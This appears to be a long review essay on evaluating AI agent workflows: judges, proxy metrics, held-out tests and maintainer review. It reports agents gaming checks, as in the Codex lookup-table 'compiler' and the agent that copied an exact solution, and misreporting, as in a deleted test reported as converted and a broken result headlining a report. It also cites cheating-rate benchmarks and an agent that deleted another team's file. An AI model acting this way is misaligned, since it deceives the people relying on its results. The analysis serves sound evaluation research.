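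A stronger model makes more difference when the evidence is available but hard to find. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) compares model judges with human labels for 140 web-browsing sessions.

| Judge | Failed sessions passed | Successful sessions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
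| New verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

Upgrading the model made the WebVoyager judge much stricter, so it passed fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. The new verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than the upgraded judge. It selects the most relevant screenshots for each requirement, so the model doesn't have to search through all of them at once.

However, Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier using these same sessions, and they estimate that better-written criteria account for about half of its gain in agreement with people. On a second collection of 106 sessions, the verifier passed 8% of failures, compared with 28% for the upgraded judge, but rejected 31% of successes, compared with 18%. The upgrade alone cut false passes by more than half in both collections, so capability clearly mattered too.

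A model judge can fail to use extra evidence. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested a judge that read an agent's full transcript and the source code of the benchmark's grader. The judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it was also given the server's complete logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on clean runs. The benchmark therefore uses a fixed program to check every criterion that can be written as a rule, and a model only for the rest.

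A judge can also collect evidence itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that verifying a result outside the transcript requires rereading files, querying databases or rerunning important steps before the verdict. *AJ-Bench* (2026) found that judges with tools and access to the environment were substantially more accurate than judges that only read. Such a judge can serve as an external measurement if it reads the primary objective directly and the agent can't alter what it reads.

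In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes an evaluator that opens the finished application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. In a music program, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound. The separate evaluator was far easier to make skeptical than the agent that had built the program, but it started out lenient. In early runs it found real faults, rated them as minor and approved the work. Its grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions. The evaluator also "can't actually hear", so its feedback on the quality of the music was less useful. The post reports one engineer's experience without a controlled comparison, but it shows that an evaluator can inspect one part of a product directly and still have no access to another.

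### When the external count is wrong

In one cycle of the sign-up experiment, the agent proposed removing email verification for new users. The simulated count rose by 7. The judge refused the change because it would inflate the number of unverified sign-ups. The study scored this as a mistake, one of the three refusals behind the 37.5%.

Many owners would agree with the judge. If they did, its record would improve to four of eleven bad changes accepted and two of seven good ones refused. The results under the other gates would also look a little worse, because removing a verification step accounted for 9 of the 104 conversions at the peak of the run in the table.

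The simulator counts a sign-up from an invented address the same as any other, so the count is only a proxy for gaining real users, even though the agent can't tamper with it. Park and Choi acknowledge that an external gate tied to a narrow metric can recreate the proxy problem one level up. A judge with knowledge of what people usually want from a sign-up page can detect this problem, even though it predicts the count badly.

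Programmed checks can also contain plain errors. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, people reviewed a sample of runs on which a model judge and a programmed check disagreed. They agreed with the judge on 34 of the 36 runs that only the judge had passed, and with the program on 19 of the 24 that only the program had passed. The stricter of the two was therefore usually wrong. A workflow with an external gate could also run a model judge, without letting it affect the gate's decision, and have a person review the cases where the two disagree.

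### Rubrics that reduce over-crediting

Some workflows must rely on a judge because checking the result is too slow or would mean placing a real order or issuing a real refund. The main danger is then *over-crediting*, or passing a run that failed. Advani's judges made this error, tending to accept a confident closing message as evidence of completion.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (August 2026), Quinn, Dylan and colleagues tried to reduce over-crediting by improving the judge's written instructions. A judge first applies a generic rubric to runs whose true outcomes are known. A model then reads the misjudged runs and rewrites the rubric to describe the signs of success or failure that the judge overlooked. After several rounds, the researchers keep the version whose verdicts best match the outcomes of a separate set of runs, and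 test it on new tasks.

The judge passed nine of 52 failed customer-service runs (17.3%) with the generic rubric and six (11.5%) with the new one. This is a reduction of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as often. On 47 failed runs of an online shopping task, the number passed fell only from 23 to 22.

The two rubrics led to different verdicts on just three of the customer-service runs, and the new rubric's verdict was right each time. In one of them, a booking tool returned an error because the payment amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The error message was in the transcript, so a judge with a better rubric could find it. The judge in the sign-up experiment could not have known how many visitors would convert, whatever rubric it used.

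Three cases are weak evidence, since chance would produce such a one-sided split about a quarter of the time. The judge was also a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it recognized only two of the ten successful customer-service runs with either rubric. With the new rubric it passed eight runs, six of which had failed. A gate built on this judge would still be wrong about three of every four runs it accepted, despite a false-pass rate of 11.5%. The two figures differ so much because most of the runs tested were failures. Rejecting every run would have reduced the false-pass rate to zero and raised the judge's overall accuracy from 77.4% to 83.9%.

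Quinn and colleagues consider false passes the more serious error, because a false pct can put a broken agent into service while a false rejection only leads to a retry. That is reasonable when the judge screens finished agents. But in a loop that undoes every rejected change, a false rejection also discards an improvement that the agent may never propose again. The two rewrites that the judge rejected over suspected broken links would have added 15 and 16 conversions, each more than the decline from 104 to 91 in the self-verdict run.

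## Research agents whose development score stops predicting the target

The sign-up simulator could count conversions after every edit, but research agents can rarely measure their target that often. They instead use a *development score*, the result of an internal test they check after each experiment. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as two evaluators that apply the same objective to different data. The agent can use one freely while it searches, and the other measures whether the improvement carries over.

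Sometimes an agent improves its development score without improving on the target at all. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a cheaper way to test AI models that operate computers. It had to choose 32 of 107 tasks and use a model's results on those 32 to predict its score on the full set. The agent had results from six models, and its development score was the prediction error when it left out each model in turn. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error went from 3.90 to 4.00. There are more than a trillion trillion ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so it isn't surprising that some of them match six known scores almost perfectly.

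*AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments with agents in machine-learning competitions, where choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its development score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the difference partly to agents gaming scores they report themselves, and partly to using the same data to guide the search and pick the winner, which favors entries that scored well by chance. Programming errors can also inflate the development score. However, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) points out that many heavily reused benchmarks have stayed informative, so a long search doesn't always make the development score uninformative.

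### The A-Evolve-Training campaign

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) document round by round how a development score stopped predicting the target. Their system at Amazon further trained Nemotron, an open language model with 30 billion parameters, for an NVIDIA competition. The model had to work out the hidden rules behind logic puzzles, including some about equations and strings of bits. The system's target was its score on the competition's public leaderboard.

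Eight agents worked in parallel in each round. Seven each explored one kind of change, such as a different mix of training data, and the eighth reran the baseline to show how much scores varied by chance. Another agent compiled the results and compared the development and leaderboard scores. A "meta agent" then rewrote the search instructions for the next round. It couldn't edit a fixed set of rules, one of which gave the leaderboard score priority over the development score.

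| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Starting point written by people |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Improving basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combining improvements and measuring noise |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Raising the development score, especially on equations |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalancing the types of puzzle |

The development and target scores rose together for two rounds, so it made sense to pursue a higher development score. By round 2, however, random variation between training runs was large enough that small gains were no longer reliable.

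Equation puzzles were the model's most obvious weakness, and their development score had long been stuck at about 0.65. In round 3 the agents raised it to as much as 0.82, and the overall development score reached 0.93 to 0.94. Other puzzle types probably improved too, since a 17-point gain on equations could explain the whole rise only if equations made up more than half of the test. The leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

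The system investigated with *probes*, training runs that each changed a single variable. Some raised the development score with synthetic training data, but the leaderboard score did not rise. Another gave equation puzzles less weight in training, which made the model worse at them on the development test but did not lower its leaderboard score. If equations had been holding back the leaderboard score, the synthetic data should have raised it and the reduced weight should have lowered it.

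Probes like these need a common starting point. Every candidate in the campaign began from the same training setup, and winning candidates never replaced it. In an earlier version, specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work. Shi and colleagues abandoned that version because unnoticed differences accumulated along with the intended changes.

In round 4, the meta agent switched from asking for a higher development score to asking for changes that might lower it while raising the leaderboard score, such as giving less weight to overrepresented puzzle types. The agents also used a reweighted score to choose among saved versions of the model, and treated development gains as suspect until an external test confirmed them. The development score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86, which put the entry eighth out of roughly 4,000, one point behind the leader.

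### How strong the evidence is

Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But its human designers had already told it to trust the leaderboard and watch the gap between the two scores. The system itself found which puzzles were responsible for the gap and proposed a search that could lower the development score. Those contributions are useful, but the system did not discover unprompted that a metric had failed.

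It is also unclear whether the new search rule helped. The leaderboard score rose by one point (0.01) in round 4, the same as in round 3 under the old rule. According to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, a participant in the same competition warned that repeated submissions could differ by a few points. Chance could explain the round 4 gain, and it could also have hidden a small loss when the system gave equations less weight. The divergence in round 3 is more convincing, because the development score rose by nine points and the leaderboard score by only one. But this was a single campaign with one base model, and nobody has replicated it.

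The public leaderboard was itself a proxy. The system used its results every round to decide what to try next, so the search could gradually adapt to the leaderboard's particular questions. NVIDIA decided the final ranking on a separate private leaderboard, where one entry that had ranked second on the public leaderboard finished sixth. Shi and colleagues call their 0.86 a held-out score, but it comes from the public leaderboard on June 1, 2026, which the system had already used to guide four rounds of search.

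### A coherence score that rewarded tiny clusters

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve weeks of automated research on Amazon's book recommendations. Unlike A-Evolve, which had a second score to check against, neither of the paper's two systems had a measurement of what customers did with the results during that time.

One system sorted millions of books into a hierarchy of clusters by giving each book a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code belonged to the same broad cluster, and each further code narrowed the group. The agent tried to raise a score called weighted coherence:

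0.5 × *L*₁ + 0.3 × *L*₂ + 0.2 × *L*₃

Here *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ are the average similarity of books within a cluster at the first three levels. The agent found it could raise the score just by making more codes available, which split the books into finer clusters. A cluster of two nearly identical thrillers is more coherent than a cluster of two hundred, but it helps someone browsing for a thriller very little. At the deeper levels, many clusters shrank to a single book.

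The agent couldn't edit the program that calculated the score. Chandran and colleagues list this restriction among their safeguards against gaming. It prevents tampering, but here the agent only changed a setting it was allowed to change. The researchers responded by limiting the number of levels and adding a measure of whether clusters were usable. They also began to track genre purity, or how well a cluster keeps to one genre.

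These guardrails blocked the easy way to raise the score, but they didn't produce a usable hierarchy. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for coherence, genre purity and median cluster size at the same time. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the targets conflict, although a failed search can't prove that no solution exists. Because of this result, the team decided to stop tuning the model and write a separate program to adjust the clusters afterwards.

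The final coherence score, 0.735, was 2.1 times the hand-tuned baseline of 0.348. Most of the gain came in the first phase, and Chandran and colleagues list a larger set of codes among the decisions behind it. So some of the improvement may have come from the same change that made the clusters too small.

The second system searched for books that a customer was likely to buy next. Nobody could have seen "metric fixation" in it, because its only metric came from past purchases and tests with live customers were still under way. That is a more accurate account than Chandran and colleagues' argument that the system couldn't suffer from the problem because it had no competing criteria.

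This second system also shows that an agent can look beyond its score. While working on something else, its agent noticed that about 83% of the catalogue was missing from the search index and designed a method to add those books. No one had asked for this, and the method did not raise the agent's score. The agent could spot the gap because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

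### Metrics that cannot answer the question

People chose the metric in the examples so far. When agents choose it, they often pick one that doesn't fit the question. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of models and agent software on 100 tasks based on published science, with each run going from an initial idea to a finished report. A judge agent then examined the code, data and logs, and found "metric misalignment", a metric that fails to reflect the research objective, in 68.1% of the 800 runs. It was among the ten most common failures for every combination, including those with the strongest models.

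One task concerned small businesses' use of digital technology. The original study measured how accurately a model could make predictions. The agent's calculations were sound, but it instead reported the difference in adoption between businesses of different sizes.

This example also raises a doubt about the 68.1% figure. Fei and colleagues gave the agents only the background to each study and the problem it had left open, not the published results, so an agent that chose a different metric from the original scientists may have answered a different reasonable question. The judge also raised false alarms, which made up about 15% of the failures it reported on 50 runs that people had labeled. Fei and colleagues don't give a separate false-alarm rate for metric misalignment.

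Supplying a metric didn't solve the problem. On one of the 30 tasks that had an explicit target, an agent was supposed to learn from examples how to solve a differential equation. It found the exact solution in the task's instructions and submitted that without opening the training data, so its error was close to zero even though it had learned nothing from the examples.

An agent can also measure the right quantity and then ignore it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from an earlier evaluation of The AI Scientist, Sakana's automated research system. The task was to make neural network training more energy-efficient by reducing the computation required without losing accuracy. The system tried a new training schedule and recorded increases in both accuracy and computation. Its paper nevertheless claimed improved training efficiency, with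 the accuracy figures as the main evidence.

Rasheed and colleagues explain that the AI Scientist's paper-review module checked only whether a paper was internally consistent, such as whether its methods matched its results. It didn't compare the metric with the original objective. They recommend keeping an explicit record that links the objective to the metric and to the decision to accept a result. In this case, even a simple rule rejecting any increase in computation would have caught the mistake.

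### When the agent writes the metric

*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) argues that agents should revise the metric as they work, because agents exploit the errors in any fixed objective. But an agent that can revise its own metric can also make it easier to satisfy, so something other than the agent has to check the metric.

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, used agreement between metrics as the check. Their agents designed programs to solve large 3-SAT problems quickly. 3-SAT is a standard logic problem in which a program must find true-or-false values for many variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. Because large tests take a lot of computing time, the agents needed proxies that could identify promising programs from smaller tests. The collection grew to 42 proxies, and people wrote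 only the first.

Every proxy ranks all the programs, and a weighted vote combines the rankings. To set the weights, the system compares each pair of rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A proxy's weight is proportional to

max(median τ, 0) × 0.9^age

where the median is over its comparisons with all the other proxies, and age is the number of rounds since its creation. A proxy that mostly disagrees with the rest therefore has no vote. A meta-agent also reviews the proxies periodically and can raise or lower their weights. The agents can't change the schedule of test problems.

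The vote corrected at least one serious error. The human-written proxy, which extrapolated from small problems to large ones, ranked design 247 second out of 414. That program had never been run on a problem with more than 320 variables, but its results so far fitted a smooth curve almost perfectly. The vote ranked it 172nd because other proxies gave credit for large problems a program had solved.

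Agreement among proxies is still weak evidence of accuracy, particularly when one language model writes nearly all of them. A group of 23 similar proxies held 74% of the voting weight. The meta-agent was supposed to guard against such dominance, but its adjustments increased the group's share to 90%. Several earlier proxies also wrongly used the recorded share of unsolved problems as a failure rate, although each test stopped once more than half the problems were solved.

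Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the methods on *reach*, a measure that none of the proxies controlled. They defined a program's reach as the largest problem size at which it solved more than half of 100 problems within a set number of steps. Each search in the table started from a program with a reach of 453 and produced 166 new designs.

| What guided the search | Final reach |
|---|---|
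| Vote with meta-agent review | 1,280 |
| Vote without review | 905 |
| Human-written proxy alone, first run | 2,560 |
| Human-written proxy alone, second run | 640 |

The human-written proxy produced both the best and the worst result. Zhang and colleagues argue that the vote gives a more stable ranking, but one run of each version is too few to show that the vote leads to better or more consistent searches.

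On new problems with 2,560 variables, the program that led the vote needed less than a thirty-eighth as many steps as a tuned version of the original. A generator had built each of these problems around a known solution. The program's advantage did not carry over to hard problems generated without a built-in solution, where it needed about 124,000 steps and the tuned original needed 71,000.

*Janus* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which a language model writes the proxy formulas but real measurements decide which formula to use and set its parameters. As the search reaches new kinds of designs, the system collects more measurements and updates the proxy. A formula that agrees with all the others can still be rejected in favor of one that fits the measurements better. The main limitation is that measurements are scarce, and most come from designs the search already favored.

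### Why one loop changed course

These projects used different models, tasks and budgets, so comparing them can't show why A-Evolve changed course and the others didn't. The most plausible explanation is that its designers connected the target to the search. The system received a leaderboard score in every round, had a rule for which score to trust, and could change its next set of experiments in response.

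The other agents each lacked part of this. The agent choosing 32 tasks never saw its error on the seventh model, so even a more skilled agent could not have found the problem. The AI Scientist had figures for both accuracy and cost, but no rule that made cost decisive. In the book-clustering project, only people could change what the agent was optimising.

An agent may notice a problem and carry on regardless, so noticing is not enough. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and did not fix it. One agent reported that a simple model for predicting a building's energy demand had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent noted that the neural network was almost certainly broken and called the result "uninterpretable", but it still opened the report's abstract with the 22.4% figure. The agent in Park and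 Choi's deployment also noticed that sign-ups were stagnating and carried on.

A late correction may also be harder. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) argues that research loops gradually narrow their proposals to the kinds of edit that reliably raise the internal metric, whether or not the underlying system improves. A-Evolve assigned each agent a different kind of change, which probably helped keep other kinds of edit available.

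A target score that guides the search is no longer independent of it. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of software for identifying passages in Quran recitations, gave the agents 151 recordings, held back another 107, and scored only the finished programs on the second set. This keeps the final score independent, but the score comes too late to redirect an agent during the search. A workflow that needs both guidance and an independent final score has to split its target data between the two, as NVIDIA did with its public and private leaderboards.

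## From passed tests to released software

Coding agents get feedback far more often than most research agents because a test suite can run after every edit. But passing tests is still a proxy for what the owner of a software project usually wants, which is a program that people use. Several measures lie between the two: whether the code passes tests the agent has never seen, whether the project's maintainers would accept it, whether it reaches a release, and whether anyone uses that release. No study follows the same code through every stage. The available figures come from different agents, projects and years, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful overall figure.

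### Visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the first step. Each of its 30 tasks gives an agent a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that the agent can run without limit. The smallest task is a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines. The largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

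Each visible test covers one feature, while the held-out tests combine several. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might need all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both suites, so a complete program would too. The study's main measure is

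gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode about 2,000 times in all. Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings. Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 points lower under each of three search strategies. One of these strategies, Karpathy's autoresearch loop, produced Codex's largest gap but did better than a more elaborate tree search for OpenCode, so no strategy was reliably safer.

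The gap grew with the length of the task. On tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. On tasks with solutions over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. The 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. That slope describes the worst runs, and length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

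Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of ways features can interact, which rises much faster than the number of features. Thinner testing probably also contributed, because the long tasks averaged 54 visible tests and the short ones 53, although the long reference solutions were about nine times the size. An owner who added tests in proportion to the code might see a smaller increase.

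More searching did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Adding combination tests to the visible suite cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but raised it by 25 points on a C compiler and barely changed it on several other tasks. Extra tests seem to help when the agent could do the work but had no signal that it was needed, and to help less when the combinations are hard to implement.

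### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and held-out test results a "reward hacking gap", but most of it didn't come from deliberate tricks. In a typical database program, the code for each feature worked on its own but didn't share information with the rest. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that the agent that wrote it wasn't cheating on purpose.

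A gap can also appear when agents haven't optimised against the tests. If each feature works in 90% of situations and a held-out test needs three features at once, the program will pass about 73% of those tests (0.9³). The gap is therefore a good estimate of how far a visible score overstates the program's quality, but it doesn't reliably show how often agents cheat.

The most extreme case did involve an exploit. Codex had to write a C compiler, but it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search compared only visible scores, so it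 selected the table.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but every model still had one. The strongest agents in the study used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Several generations of better models have since been released, so the gaps on the same tasks may well be smaller today.

### Code that maintainers would accept

A program may pass held-out tests even though nobody wants to maintain it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, has compared tests with human review twice. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each to resolve. The agent never saw the maintainers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

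METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand. None was ready to merge into the project, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
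| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a fair sign that the code worked but was nearly unrelated to the other four problems. The percentages are very rough because only four submissions passed. METR's staff did the reviewing without the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

A submission that isn't ready to merge can still save time, though a yes-or-no measure of acceptance would count it as zero. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each submission that had passed the tests, while the original tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. By that estimate, about two thirds of the work was done.

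In the second study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real issues in open-source software. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

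The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions were a noisy measure. METR corrected for this noise by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After the correction, roughly half of the test-passing patches would not have been good enough to accept, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. Without the correction, the difference was 35 points.

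It is hard to tell whether the correction is too harsh or too generous to the agents. The human patches had already gone through rounds of feedback, while the agents had one attempt, and a maintainer might have recognised an old patch. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four passing submissions in the earlier study. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, since better instructions or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the faults.

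Good code can also fail tests. OpenAI has pointed out that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. Among 27 issues where maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, METR found only one where a failed patch was valid. People had already screened the benchmark it used for overly strict tests, so the rate may be higher elsewhere.

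METR's data show that a strict measure can also hide progress. The share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many of the newer model's failures were only matters of code quality, whereas the older model's patches had failed the tests outright. An owner tracking only acceptance would have missed that progress. The study offers only weak evidence that the gap between passing tests and passing review is widening, and that evidence mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

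### A standard of acceptance that moves

METR's maintainers read each patch carefully because that was their job in the study. In ordinary projects, acceptance is becoming a weaker signal of a patch's quality. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project's code) and found that reviewers now leave about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, whether or not AI wrote the code.

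About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI involvement received a formal human review. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight points lower, but the difference vanished when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people produced with AI had received no review or comment from anyone except the submitter.

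A rising count of merged changes could therefore mean better code, easier approval or both. The difference matters because companies increasingly use that count as a target.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the result using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

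Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, but AI was not responsible for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and controlled for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use was linked to a gain of a factor of 1.46, most of which built up with accumulated use. Developers chose how much to use the tools, so this figure isn't purely an effect of AI. A simpler estimate of the average jump after adoption, 42%, fell to between 14% and 18% under two stricter methods, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

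People do not appear to have split single changes into several pull requests, although a public target encourages this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and little changed around the date of the announcement. Longer working time explained at most a fifth of the gain. Merged changes were no more likely than before to need reversing.

He and colleagues read this as evidence against gaming of the metric, but add that it doesn't establish the value of the extra code. Bug fixes grew even faster than new features, by a factor of 2.6. The study can't show whether these fixes repaired old faults or faults in new AI-written code. If a developer merges a bug on Monday and its repair on Tuesday, the company's metric counts two units of progress.

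The steady reversal rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and people were reading less of the code. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose to more than ten times its earlier level.

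### From written code to releases

The company's metric covered work only up to the merge. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain beyond that point, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete tools raised the number of *commits* (saved batches of edits) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

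The gain was much smaller at later stages. MIT Sloan reports that the extra coding led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The trade publication LeadDev also gives figures for lines of code and pull requests, but puts the rise in releases at 20%.

| Measure | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% (20% according to LeadDev) |

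An owner who tracked lines of code would report a gain about 25 times larger than one who tracked releases. Neither number is false.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. AI speeds up coding, but people still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release. This resembles the research workflow that could read 600 papers an hour but check only 15. Here, though, human effort and AI can replace each other slightly. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero when two inputs can't replace each other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25.

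A simplified example shows how restrictive that value is. If AI and human effort count equally and both start at 1, the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is

output = ((AI⁻³ + human⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

Raising the AI input by 180%, to 2.8, increases output by only 24%, and even unlimited AI input would increase it by only 26%. With AI at 2.8, 25% more human effort would lift the total gain to 53%. The equal weights are an assumption made for illustration. The estimate describes the study period, and human effort will limit output less if agents take over reviewing and releasing.

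The last step is for people to use the released software. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. The new apps could have been poor, or people could have had no more time to spend on apps, so that even excellent new ones mostly drew users from others. The distinction matters to a company with one product, because its own usage could rise while the total stayed flat. Total usage may also have stayed flat because people take time to discover new software.

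### Passing without doing the work

Most of the losses so far have come from honest work that fell short, but agents also sometimes obtain the passing score by other means. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Because the definition depends on intent, researchers who measure reward hacking have to decide what counts.

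In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

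| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order of neighboring models is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. General ability doesn't explain the order either, since Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the best models at writing job-shop programs. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how clearly each scenario states its boundaries. The company pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

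An average cheating rate can hide how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, as does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The first model would be harmless in most workflows but useless in one that resembles the scenario where it cheats.

Long workflows also make small rates of cheating matter more. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of cycles, independently each time, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 cycles would be about 55%. The gate can also raise the share of cheats among accepted changes, because a cheat is more likely to pass than an honest attempt. If 4% of proposals were cheats and all of them passed, while 20% of honest proposals passed, about 17% of accepted changes would be cheats.

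Cheats may not be independent either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, with no earlier work to copy, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% among those that saw one an AI reviewer had rejected. One cheat in a workflow's log could therefore lead to more, even if the gate rejected it.

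Vaid's 33% and Gray Swan's 0.8% are compatible because the models and tasks differed, and an agent could take the statement that passing work "is accepted" to describe the whole job.

User reports add examples but don't show how often these problems occur. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public complaints about agents. A classifier labeled 6.0% as reward hacking, 2.4% as faking a metric and 1.2% as tampering with tests. These are shares of complaints, and the number of sessions without a complaint is unknown. Cheating and overselling can also occur together, as when an agent in Transluce's collection deleted a test it couldn't convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

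### How well judges and held-out tests detect cheating

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming problems where an agent could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or editing the test files. It compared three ways of detecting this with human review: held-out tests, AI judges that read the work, and a check for edits to the test files. The AI judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little.

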